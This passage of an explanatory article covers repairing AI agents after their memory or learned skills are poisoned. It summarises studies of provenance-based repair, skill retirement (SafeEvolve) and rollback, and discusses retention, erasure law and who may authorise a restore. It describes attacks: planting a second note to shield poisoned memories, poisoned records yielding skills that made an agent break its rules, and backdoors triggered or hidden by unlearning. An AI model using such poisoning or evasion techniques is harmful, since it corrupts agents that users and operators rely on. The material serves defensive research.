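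*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a memory already diagnosed as faulty and traces its effects through claims, plans, actions and new memories. The system keeps a result if an unaffected source also supports it, and reruns only the steps needed to correct the final answer. In 150 test cases, it corrected the answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a language model that judged what to repair. But it repaired the memory less well than the answer. The original failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the language model, which recomputed more.

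An attacker could also exploit the rule about support by planting a second note to protect descendants of the first. The rule requires only one unaffected source, even if that source backs only part of the claim, and the system accepts any memory that nobody has diagnosed as faulty.

Skills are particularly likely to persist after their source is removed. In *SkillJack* (2026), an agent derived skills from poisoned task records, and those skills led it to violate its rules in 10 of 25 tasks. After the researchers deleted the records, the skills still led to violations in eight tasks.

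Some poisoned entries also contain something true, like the note about Supplier B, which includes a real delivery time. *memorywire* (2026) includes such mixed entries in a test with 30 poisoned memories. The test scores recovery as the harmonic mean of the poison removed and the useful memory kept, multiplied by resistance to the poison's return. Doing nothing and wiping the memory both score zero. None of the automatic methods that preserved the rest of the memory removed any mixed entries, so the system sets them aside for a person to review. Detectors that judged entries by their content scored only 0.036, since a plausible falsehood has no obvious warning sign.

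Copies in other agents and actions in the outside world are harder still to undo. *MemTX* (2026) revokes false beliefs and quarantines the summaries, index entries and shared copies derived from them. It can reverse some actions in principle but records others, such as a completed refund, as permanent. It does not repair derivations that nobody recorded. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found almost no work on rolling back several agents together. If the colleague's assistant belongs to another company, the owner may only be able to send a warning.

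### Retiring risky skills

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) presents SafeEvolve, which removes skills from use when evidence builds up against them. When the agent writes a skill, a model estimates its risk and flags unsafe passages. A second model may delete or narrow those passages but cannot add text. When the agent looks for a skill, SafeEvolve weighs each candidate's usefulness against its risk. If a task ends in harm, every skill the agent retrieved for it gets a mark, and SafeEvolve retires any skill with too many marks or too much risk.

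The researchers tested it on OpenClaw with two methods of learning skills. Each agent worked through nine malicious tasks mixed with nine harmless ones, then did three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skills. These final tasks totaled 150.

| Version | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the useful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
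| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 17.3% | 5.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP, which tries to preserve useful steps | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Mao and colleagues emphasise that SafeEvolve changed usefulness by only 0.4 percentage points during learning. In the new session, however, it reduced usefulness by 12.7 points. Retirement seems to reduce usefulness especially sharply. The full system caused harm in six of the 150 final tasks and the version without retirement in eight, but the full system completed 30 fewer useful tasks. The difference of two harmful tasks could easily be due to chance, although retirement also halved the retrieval of unsafe skills, any of which might cause harm later.

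SafeEvolve can withdraw a skill it has marked, but the study did not test whether it could find everything derived from that skill. Learning also stopped before the final session, so the results don't show whether a retired behaviour would return in a newly written skill.

An October 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues found the same gap throughout the field, with sparse evidence on repairing descendants and on what happens once learning resumes. None of the 12 groups of tests it compared directly tested rollback or verified that a deletion was complete, and only two gave partial evidence about rollback. The survey proposes letting the repaired system learn for a stated number of further updates and then repeating the same safety tests. For the email assistant, that could mean repeating them after another month of ordinary mail, including new invoices from Supplier B.

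### Records that recovery needs and privacy law may not allow

An operator cannot create a clean copy after the attack. Recovery needs several things from before it:

- Saved versions of the learned state, with the date of each.
- The original inputs and feedback, in order, for replay.
- Links from each item to whatever the system derived from it, including copies sent elsewhere.
- The versions of the learning code and settings in use at the time.
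- A record of payments and other outside actions.

The operator should keep these records where the learning system cannot change them, such as in a tamper-evident log. Chen and colleagues add that an investigator should quarantine the poison and record its links before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find its descendants.

Deciding how long to keep saved copies of the software is difficult. If an attacker began corrupting its learning on day 10, a company that deletes copies after 30 days would have no clean copy left on day 40. An attacker who knows the limit can wait until the clean copies are gone. Keeping one copy a month for longer would help and take little extra storage, but rolling back to one would discard more learning.

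These records also contain other people's emails, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have personal data erased. That right may also cover saved weights. *Hard to Forget* (2021) cites legal scholars who argue that a model can itself count as personal data. If a customer asked for deletion on day 20, restoring the day-9 copy would bring the deleted data back.

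The operator therefore needs a list of deletions to repeat after every rollback, ideally one that identifies records without containing their text. The operator can also encrypt each contributor's inputs with a separate key and destroy that key on request. This makes the inputs unreadable in every backup but does not remove their effect on saved weights. Anyone who repeats the learning later will have to do it without those inputs. Setting a fixed retention period and telling users about it seems better than keeping everything in case of an attack.

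### Who may order a rollback

A rollback can also help an attacker. If the day-9 assistant had a flaw that the vendor fixed on day 15, restoring that version would bring back the flaw. It could also bring back a permission that the owner had withdrawn. The Update Framework has a rule against old versions for this reason.

Another risk is that a competitor of the printing firm could falsely claim that the firm's invoices were poisoned, so that the assistant discards what it has learned about them. Even a valid request to delete data can do harm. Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, planted a weak signal during training that became a working backdoor when the model unlearned harmless examples. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) hides a backdoor behind camouflage that unlearning removes. In *Hard to Forget*, the attacker instead chooses data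 that increases the computation needed to carry out later deletion requests.

More people should be able to suspend a learned skill than to restore an old version or permanently delete learned state. The owner, the vendor or an automatic monitor could suspend a suspicious skill immediately, because the suspension is easy to lift later. Restoring or deleting should need approval from someone who has checked the evidence, or from two such people if the product has many users. The learning system itself should not be able to authorize either change, since an attacker who can influence it might then choose which version is restored or what is deleted.

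The restored version should also pass the current admission gate, including tests for flaws found since it was saved. Current permissions, security fixes and deletion requests should stay in force, so that the rollback affects only what the system learned. Because the repair decision may still be wrong, Chen and colleagues recommend letting users and auditors challenge it and have it reopened, and giving them enough information to see where an item came from and what happened to anything derived from it.
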